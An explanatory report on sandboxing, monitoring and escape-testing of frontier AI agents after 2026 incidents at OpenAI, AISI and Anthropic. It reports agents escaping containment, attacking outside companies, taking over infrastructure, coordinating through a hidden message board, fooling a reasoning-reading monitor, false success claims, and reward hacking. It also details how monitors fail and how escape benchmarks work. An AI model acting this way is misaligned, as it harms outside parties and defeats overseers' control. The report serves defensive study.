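| OpenAI | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code; package store removed from the affected research environment; offline environments for frontier training | In August, moving paused workloads to the new environments and isolating or replacing the remaining shared services | Which destinations remain approved and which supporting services remain |
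| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber sandboxes; clusters that block outbound traffic by default; rules for outside testers | In August, correcting sandbox misconfigurations and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | The type of isolation and which shared services it retired |

OpenAI's published design is the most complete of the three, partly because its incident exposed the most layers. The design also has the most to protect, since it has to contain models during training as well as evaluation. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to all cyber-related workloads and to any workload involving Astra. A significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments.

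AISI changed less of its basic structure because its main gap was the network. It has also published the code of its sandboxing toolkit, so outsiders can inspect that part of the design.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. In evaluations that used its earlier sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. These results are encouraging about the isolation software but less so about how people set it up, which was also the weakness in the incidents on the partner's systems. Anthropic can correct its own settings, but its new rules still leave outside testers to build their own sandboxes.

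## How are test runs watched and stopped?

Barriers can fail without anyone noticing, so testers also need to watch their runs and be able to stop them. In several of the 2026 incidents, nobody at the organisation running the test knew anything was wrong. At other times, staff at OpenAI had seen part of the problem but let the run continue, or took hours to stop it. Better detection would have helped only where nobody had noticed a problem.

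### The record of detection

The earliest confirmed case of an agent writing a file to OpenAI's package store dates from April 20. About five weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report does not say what the team did about it.

On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an *ExploitGym* evaluation and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before, and they kept it for another week.

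The next alert came on July 5, after the store had stopped working. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over the store, and they preserved its storage as evidence before OpenAI rebuilt it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had already identified the board on June 27. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

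OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between that restart and July 19. During those 12 days, agents broke out of containers, attacked Hugging Face and took over the store again. They also ran into the outbound block on July 9, which looks like a missed chance to detect them. An attempted connection from a machine that should never make one is an easily detected and fairly clear warning, but the report mentions no alert from it. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

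At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the store. Staff began stopping the *ExploitGym* runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems in that time. They read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, had control of the machine the store ran on by about 16:00, and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

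AISI reacted much faster once it had an alert, but by then its agents had been acting out of scope since July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also switched off internal access to the most capable models.

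AISI was partly lucky that the agent used Tor. An agent that opened GitHub directly would have looked much like one downloading tools, which AISI allowed. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed its four incidents while they were happening, although each run lasted at least 10 hours. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21, so the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Similarly, OpenAI learned about its own case in Irregular's tests from Irregular.

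| Case | First warning inside the organisation | What followed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | An internal team saw message-board use and forbidden internet access | Not stated | Acting |
| OpenAI, late June | Alert on June 27 | Staff let the run continue | Acting |
| OpenAI, early July | Alert on July 5 | Staff rebuilt the store and restarted evaluations on July 7 | Acting on the whole problem |
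| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | None listed | Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out | Noticing |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping runs at 17:37 | Acting quickly |
| AISI, July 25–28 | Alert on July 28 | Staff ended all runs within an hour | Noticing early |
| Anthropic, four incidents | None during the runs | Anthropic found them by searching old transcripts | Noticing |

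### Why an alert may not lead to a halt

On June 27, OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing but decided that the run could continue. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that judging it can require several specialist teams. Judging behaviour is harder in a hacking evaluation, because scanning a network is normal for an agent whose task is to break into a computer. A responder may well conclude that the alert shows the test is working.

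False alarms also make monitoring harder. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one clean run in a thousand. Over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, it would raise about 141 false alarms and at most six real ones. A reviewer who has correctly cleared the last 20 alarms will be inclined to clear the next. Anthropic has seen a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

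OpenAI's monitors now notify security and research staff of concerning activity, with the goal of doing so within 30 minutes of detection. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default on June 27, when the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The alert that day was not a false positive, so the new rule would have required the responders to pause the run, if it applied. It might not have, because the rule covers OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors and the June alert came from a network tool. OpenAI is also developing a wider set of escalation triggers, including security signals. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and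 the June responders had found evidence of both.

If staff had followed the same rule on July 19 and paused the runs 30 minutes after the 12:03 alert, the pause would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

### Signals from the network and the machine

The new monitoring systems start with ordinary security signals, which can be used without understanding what a model is trying to do. OpenAI is setting a common baseline for monitoring its research environments that covers network traffic, the use of accounts and permissions, and changes to the systems that manage its clusters. It is also adding sensors on individual machines to detect unusual behaviour, such as a program gaining rights it should not have. Where OpenAI permits a network connection, it also checks for intrusions, data leaving the environment and unusual volumes of traffic.

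OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious. They suit hacking evaluations because nobody has to decide whether an unusual command was part of the exercise. Automated probes regularly test whether the controls still work.

Signals of this kind produced the useful alerts at both OpenAI and AISI, but they are less useful when an agent misuses access that the tester gave it. A network sensor can record that an agent sent a message to a website, but a monitor usually has to read the message to determine whether the agent was requesting documentation or trying to deceive somebody.

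### A model that reads the run

The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's commands and their results, its chain of thought, or all of these. OpenAI had used such monitors for some time, mainly on its employees' use of coding agents, but had put less effort into monitoring research workloads, where the July incident happened. It has since extended the monitors to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security.

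OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. An arrangement like this can apply a quick check to nearly everything and save the slower ones for runs that already look suspicious, which is probably necessary at OpenAI's scale.

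The monitor for a hacking evaluation also needs an unusual definition of bad behaviour. Anthropic tested the filters from its released models on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The filters triggered on all three within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while processing the task's own instructions. They would also trigger on a well-behaved run, so Anthropic leaves them out of cyber evaluations.

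A good run differs from a bad one in its target, so a monitor needs to know which targets the tester allowed. Anthropic therefore requires outside testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated a scope, so a monitor would have had little to compare the runs with.

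### Why AISI uses two monitors

AISI's new design has two real-time monitors, one that can stop a step before it runs and a weaker one that sees only the agent's actions.

Withholding an agent's chain of thought can improve a monitor, because the model under suspicion writes it, and a monitor that reads bad reasoning may accept it. The drawback is that the chain of thought often gives the clearest account of what an agent is doing, as it did for OpenAI's agents in July.

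Anthropic found a case of this when it ran its monitors on the three transcripts. Its offline monitor reviews transcripts after the fact, mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted, flagging only about 1% of them. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

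| Monitor | Mythos 5 on PyPI | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters from released models, shown actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, which reviews actions in Anthropic's coding product | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor with chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, because the model wrote about the harm |
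| Offline monitor without chain of thought | About 50% | Not stated | Not flagged |

The research model's run had the opposite result. The offline monitor caught it only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The actions and their results alone did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they didn't make the harm obvious. With only an actions-only monitor, Anthropic would probably have missed this incident, and with only a monitor that read the reasoning, it would probably have missed Mythos 5's. Three transcripts are too few to show which type is better in general, but they are a good reason to use both.

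Making the second monitor a weaker model may also help. A very capable monitor could share the faults of the model it is watching, especially if the two had similar training. A weaker monitor is less likely to share them but will understand less of a complicated attack, so it makes more sense as an addition to a capable monitor than as a replacement for one.

The main limit on all these monitors is that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

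### Stopping the step or calling a person

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Anthropic's classifier for its internal evaluations triggers both. When it detects an aggressive attempt to probe or leave the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's published procedure from August instead leaves the decision to the people it pages, though OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if they did not respond promptly.

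The order matters because agents work quickly. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the PyPI run. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the model averaged roughly 28 to 95 actions every half hour. OpenAI's targets allow up to half an hour to notify staff and another half hour for them to pause the run. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Staff responding at OpenAI's target speed could have been too late to prevent those installations, whereas a monitor that blocked the upload would have prevented them.

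The break-in at Hugging Face developed over days, so a human response within an hour could have been quick enough. Automatic blocking still seems the better default for evaluations, because testers can usually repeat a run that was stopped by a false alarm.

Blocking a step is less reliable than ending the run. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points where auto mode would have blocked it, and the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block and went back to gathering information. Anthropic did only limited testing of this kind. But a model that keeps trying gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake, which is a good reason for the evaluation classifier to end the task as well as block the step.

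If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour. Anthropic therefore built a modified version of its classifier for training environments.

### Would the new monitors have caught the incidents?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a system from its coding product in which a second model checks sensitive actions before they run, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents.

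The claims are believable, particularly OpenAI's, because its agents wrote so openly about their plans. Still, the claims are weaker than they sound. OpenAI and Anthropic built or improved these monitors after the incidents, when they knew what to look for, and then tested them on the same incidents. Neither has published how often its new monitor flags harmless runs of the same evaluation, so it is hard to know how seriously a busy responder would have taken the alert.

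OpenAI's "more than a day" would hold if the page had arrived at any time before the early hours of July 10, since agents first obtained private information from Hugging Face early on July 11. But by early July 10, agents had been reaching the internet for up to two days and had already taken over the application hosted on Modal. A page at that point could have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, but not necessarily the others. It would also have had to lead to a halt, which the June alert did not.

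### Making sure that a halt works

To stop a model, staff have to find every place where it is running. OpenAI began stopping the *ExploitGym* runs on July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On July 29, it found one more saved version of a model from that family still in use and shut that down too.

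Staff also had to remove what the agents had left for later runs. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages in the package store.

AISI shut down its runs within an hour, but its job was much easier because it had 122 runs of a single evaluation. OpenAI had restarted in July with tens of thousands of agents. When its report came out in late August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task.

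*Securing AI testing environments* advises testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A rehearsal could reveal a forgotten copy of a model before there is an incident. It would also show how long a shutdown takes, which testers need to know before relying on human responders.

### Reading transcripts afterwards

Retrospective review means searching the records of finished runs for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. It can't prevent the harm in those runs, but testers can learn from it whom to notify and what to fix. They can also use the incidents it finds to test new monitors, as OpenAI now does.

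Reading a random sample works badly for rare events. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. If reviewers had read a random 5% of transcripts, they would have had only about a 30% chance of seeing even one of the seven. (The 5% is an invented figure, because Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.)

Anthropic's first search, in July, was much broader but missed the January case. The company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the cyber evaluations in which Claude could have had internet access. The agent overlooked a set of evaluations that included the January case, so the incident was not in the roughly 141,000 transcripts the reviewers examined. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

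The later, much wider search relied less on judgement about which evaluations were relevant. It included, for example, every transcript from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The first stage looked for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, which would take a person more than 17 years without a break at one minute per transcript.

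The scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. It found no others as severe, but that doesn't rule out milder cases. The first stage could also have missed an agent that did something harmful without leaving a trace of internet access. Because the second reader was a Claude model, it might sometimes have accepted another Claude model's excuses, as the offline monitor did with Mythos 5. Anthropic has since added an offline classifier to monitor its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

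AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading to review its 122 runs, and in August it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool designed to help evaluators follow what an agent did in a long transcript, choose which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the text.

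## How is containment tested against models that try to get out?

Testers can tell a model to break out and see whether it can. This finds some failures earlier than reviewing old transcripts, which reveals them only after they have happened. But a weak barrier could fail during the test and leave a capable agent outside it with instructions to attack.

AISI tests containment by nesting one sandbox inside another. The inner sandbox is the one under test, and the tester hides a flag just outside it. An agent that breaks out can read the flag, which proves the escape, but it is still inside a stronger outer sandbox. This makes the test much safer, though it relies on the outer sandbox, which it does not test.

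### Eighteen ways out of a container

AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's nested sandbox, in which each container runs inside its own virtual machine and the harness runs outside both. The flag is a line of text on the virtual machine's disk.

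The threat model (the assumptions about the attacker) favors the agent. The agent starts with a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there. It knows that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness the testers have planted. Nobody monitors the run, so it doesn't need stealth. The prompt describes the model as helping an ethical security company and permits it to do anything necessary, so the benchmark mainly measures the ability to escape rather than whether a model would try unasked. Marchand and colleagues exclude attacks on the hypervisor or the hardware, and attempts to persuade the people running the test.

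Each of the 18 scenarios contains a publicly documented type of weakness. The researchers checked that every scenario could be solved, using a reference solution. An expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently as a check. A security professional would need up to about 30 minutes for a scenario at level 1 or 2, and one to two hours for one at level 5.

| Layer | Type of weakness | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 |
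|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers | Excessive permissions, exposed services and flaws in management tools | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Runtime, the software that starts and runs each container | Overly generous settings and flaws in the runtime | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kernel | Poor separation between processes and known kernel flaws | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agents also had internet access but no search tool. Allowing that access has looked riskier since July, because the outer virtual machine does nothing to protect outsiders from an agent with an open connection.

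### What the models could do in March

The researchers gave each of nine models five attempts at every scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in 40% of their attempts at level 3, and no model escaped at level 4 or 5. To reach 49% overall, Opus 4.5 must have escaped in almost every attempt at the six easiest scenarios.

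Those six involve mistakes people make when building a test environment in a hurry, such as giving a container more privileges than it needs. Smaller models could also exploit some of these mistakes but did much worse on harder scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of attempts overall, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

An attempt often cost about a dollar. If an agent has a 40% chance of getting past a barrier, five independent attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, for about $5. The success rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added a similar number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a weakness is safe just because no agent exploited it within a given budget.

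In a separate experiment, the researchers told the two strongest models which weakness to look for. With budgets below about 100,000 tokens, both models escaped much sooner, which suggests that they had been spending most of their early effort on finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. If runs can communicate, an agent can give the next one a similar hint by leaving a note about a flaw, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

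Requiring the flag also kept models' false claims of success from distorting the results. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. A tester who relied on the model's claims would have greatly overestimated its ability to escape.

### Why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped less often, in 27% of attempts compared with 50%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (19–37% and 40–60%) do not overlap. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made GPT-5.2 less capable as an agent, though they had no access to the details of its training.

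The transcripts point at least partly to another explanation, that GPT-5.2 was less willing to do the task. It initially refused 4 of the 18 scenarios, whereas GPT-5 refused none. About 46% of its runs contained language that looked like a refusal, typically because it sought confirmation that it was authorised. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped using its tools before its token budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. But a refusal did not always end the attempt, so these figures do not show how much of the drop came from unwillingness.

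If GPT-5.2 scored lower in large part because it was unwilling to try, its score is poor evidence that containers would hold it. The model might not refuse in the middle of a different task, and somebody could train a version that refuses less, so testers need an attacker that keeps trying to escape.

### Newer models and crashed sandboxes

The benchmark's results were out of date within two months of its release. Marchand and colleagues updated the paper with four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every scenario at least once. The table shows the new results alongside some of the original ones. The newer models' success rates are calculated from their failure counts, assuming 90 attempts per model.

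| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
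| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens per attempt, so the table exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. (The updated section of the paper also puts Opus 4.5 at 56%, not 49%. That would fit 10 of the 18 scenarios solved at least once, which is a different measure.)

The agents caused the crashes by running destructive attacks, usually early in the attempt. Sometimes only the container stopped responding, and sometimes the whole virtual machine did. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because a real operator would probably notice it and the agent could do nothing further. Mythos Preview failed only when the sandbox crashed. Counting crashes as failures is a fair way to score the agent, but a sandbox that breaks under attack is still a problem for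 the tester, especially if other runs depend on the same machine.

None of these figures covers the models that testers now have to contain, such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The public scenarios are probably too easy to reveal differences between those models. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that the institute has kept a private set for its own evaluations.

The success rates also depend on the planted weaknesses. Strict settings would remove some of them and installing software updates promptly would remove others, so the rates do not estimate how often a well-maintained container fails. Marchand and colleagues still recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor at minimum, with containers inside it as a further restriction.

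### Weaknesses that nobody planted

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had discovered four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login credentials that the builders had left active on the virtual machine. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. None of the four took the agent further than an intended route would have, because the virtual machine still separated it from the host.

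The researchers closed each route and checked the transcripts of successful escapes for others. Even though they were building a test of container escapes, they had left working default credentials in place. A team building an ordinary evaluation is likely to make similar mistakes and less likely to look for them.

Testers can also check their own sandboxes by running the challenges from Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, an evaluation for AISI's Inspect framework, inside them. Eight of the 15 challenges involve escaping from a container, three involve sending data out past network filters, and four involve finding planted credentials. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of them with hints. It failed to escape in a challenge that uses a default container with no deliberate weakness. According to the documentation, a result of "contained" may mean only that the agent never made a successful attempt.

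### What an agent can learn from inside

An agent can learn something useful about a barrier without breaking it. In a study published in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. The researchers asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access and left only internal proxies (services that pass requests on) so that the agent could reach language models.

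OpenClaw identified AISI from names in the network configuration and security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username left in the container's settings. It also identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how AISI's internal proxy handled requests to AI models. One request to a service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, which was much more than the agent's task required. The agent used those names to reconstruct an accurate history of the institute's research themes.

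After each round, the researchers tried to remove the clues, but OpenClaw repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. For example, they added a proxy that hid AISI's internal addresses and gave the agent dummy credentials. The network did not force OpenClaw to use the proxy, so it connected directly to other services and found the institute's name again.

AISI gives two main reasons for concern. An agent that uses outside services could include sensitive details in its requests, either through its own reasoning or because hidden instructions on a web page manipulated it. The agent may also realise it is being tested, as OpenClaw did, and change its behaviour or deliberately underperform. Removing every detail may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

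The safest conclusion is that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of protection. They can still remove names and credentials to give the agent less help, but this study suggests that a barrier will not hold for long if it depends on the agent not knowing how the network is arranged.

### Attacking the real environment

A benchmark with planted weaknesses measures how good the attacker is at escaping. To find out how secure a particular test environment is, its owner has to attack that environment or a close copy of it.

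AISI had begun doing this before its July incident. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its research platform (a copy for trying out changes). AISI reported on July 7 that it had found and fixed several real issues.

The incident began less than three weeks later. A search for misconfigurations probably would not have prevented it, because the internet connection was working as AISI intended. An automated attacker can find places where a system does not match its design, but people still have to question the design, including whether the agents should have had internet access.

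Since the incident, AISI has added controlled escape tests of its evaluation environment, starting with weaker models, and it uses AI to review AISI's code. Starting with weaker models makes sense for safety because early tests are the most likely to find obvious holes, and a weak agent can do less with them. SandboxEscapeBench gives some reason to expect weaker models to find simple mistakes, since smaller models often did well on the most direct misconfigurations. They did badly on anything complicated, so if a weak model fails to escape, a stronger one still needs to be tested.

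Before returning to frontier training in October, OpenAI used its strongest models and large amounts of computing power to attack its new containment. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's agents had broken through the same three kinds of boundary in July. Finding these problems in a deliberate test is much better than learning of them from another company's security team, but the test also showed that new barriers alone did not solve the problem.

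OpenAI also plans regular automated tests that its most important security properties still hold. A red-teaming agent searches for any way through, and its results vary from run to run, whereas an automated test checks one specific property, such as that a sandbox cannot connect to the internet. Such a test is easy enough to repeat after every change, and would be a good way to catch the sort of open connection that led to Anthropic's incidents. But it only covers a property somebody has thought to check. A test for direct connections would have passed on July 9, when OpenAI's outbound block was working but the package store could still be used to get around it.

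Monitors also need adversarial testing, because SandboxEscapeBench neither requires agents to avoid detection nor tests whether anyone would notice them. The work of AISI's Control Red Team, which stress-tests the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, could help fill this gap, particularly for agents that try to hide what they are doing.

### A network that passed human review

AISI's Zero Energy range is strong evidence of how much human review can miss. It is a cyber range, so the agent's task is to break into a simulated network, not out of its own sandbox. Most ranges contain a route that the designers planted for the agent to find, but Zero Energy does not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range represents a company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review. Experts had found no full route through it.

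AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human helped them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This result implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

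The review was probably still worth doing. Mythos Preview had already beaten The Last Ones, AISI's older and weakly defended range, in April, whereas Zero Energy stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. But careful reviewers examined the network and missed routes that two models then found repeatedly.

The result doesn't transfer directly to sandboxes. A company network needs many accounts, services and connections for employees to do their work, and each adds a possible route for an attacker. A sandbox for one evaluation can be far simpler, and a designer can remove most of what an attacker would use. The result is more relevant to the infrastructure around the sandbox. OpenAI's research environment had shared services, cloud accounts and a cluster with hundreds of stored secrets, which made it much more like a company network than a single sandbox.

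### What a pass proves

An escape reveals a real flaw that the tester can fix. If no agent escapes, there may be no usable flaw, or the agents may have missed it. As of March, for example, no model had solved any of the five hardest scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench, although each contained a working escape route. Even after five failed attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

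The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a tester starts with a probability *π* that the barrier has a usable flaw. If there is a flaw, an agent has a chance *s* of finding and using it in each attempt. After *k* independent attempts have failed, the probability that the flaw exists is

*π*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / [*π*(1 − *s*)ᵏ + 1 − *π*].

A tester might initially put the probability of a flaw at 50% and then see five escape attempts fail. If the attacker is strong, with an *s* of 40% (the rate GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 achieved at level 3), the probability of a flaw falls to about 7%. If the attacker is weak, with an *s* of 5%, it falls only to about 44%, so the tester has learned very little.

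Testers can roughly estimate *s* by planting known flaws in a copy of their environment and counting how often the attacker finds them. Benchmarks like SandboxEscapeBench are therefore useful even to testers whose sandbox has none of the 18 weaknesses, because an agent that cannot find a planted flaw is a poor choice for finding an unknown one. The estimate will usually be too optimistic because unknown flaws are probably harder to find than documented ones. Repeated attempts by one model are also not fully independent, since it may overlook the same flaw every time.

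A sandbox that passes its escape tests can also fail later. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all its attempts on the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The environment can also change, and OpenAI's rebuilt package store stayed secure for less than two days. For high-risk evaluations, testers therefore need to repeat the escape tests when a substantially stronger model arrives and after any change to the sandbox or the services around it.

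A containment test covers only the boundary that the tester chose, even when the attacker is strong. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so it doesn't test whether the virtual machine around a container would hold. AISI's virtual machines would have passed an escape test in July, but the agent didn't need to escape them to attack the GitHub project.

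## How have test design and the rules for running tests changed?

Testers can strengthen containment and also give agents fewer reasons to try to escape. After its July incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym*. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If agents worked on every task about equally often, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

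### Why agents with impossible tasks go out of scope

*ExploitGym* had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's 198 tasks may also include some that are possible but too hard for current models. The agent's situation is much the same either way, because every legitimate approach fails while the agent still has budget to try something else.

OpenAI's models rarely gave up on an *ExploitGym* task. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working, which gives it more time to find the board. The factor of 47 therefore probably reflects both the impossible tasks and the longer runs, and the two effects are hard to separate.

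AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how difficult a task it can solve, so shortening runs may make a model look weaker than it is. Testers can instead avoid repeating hopeless runs. AISI's open-source tool optstop ends an evaluation where the estimates are already precise or stable enough. AISI presents it as a way to direct computing power to where it is most useful. Since a task that agents fail every time soon gives a stable estimate, the tool might also reduce the number of agents left working on impossible tasks.

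Impossible tasks are also harmful during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and rewards reinforce whatever worked. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to save a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained administrator rights and used them to change the time, and it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

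To test the effect of flawed training tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

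The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but the training was an extreme case because all 80 environments were open to cheating. When Anthropic froze its normal training environments for about a month in April to check them, it flagged just over a tenth for problems of any kind, including broken tasks, and returned those to use only after repairs. Ordinary training would presumably have a weaker effect.

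AISI's incident gives less support to the idea that impossible tasks are to blame, because its agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the right instructions. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it does not think its faulty prompts fully explain what happened. The *Incident Report* does not compare how often agents went out of scope with and without the faulty prompts, so it does not show how much the prompts mattered.

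AISI also had evidence that the problem went beyond a few faulty prompts. On July 21, four days before the first out-of-scope action in its incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Repairing broken tasks should reduce the number of attempts, but testers still have to design containment for those that remain.

### Checking that a task works

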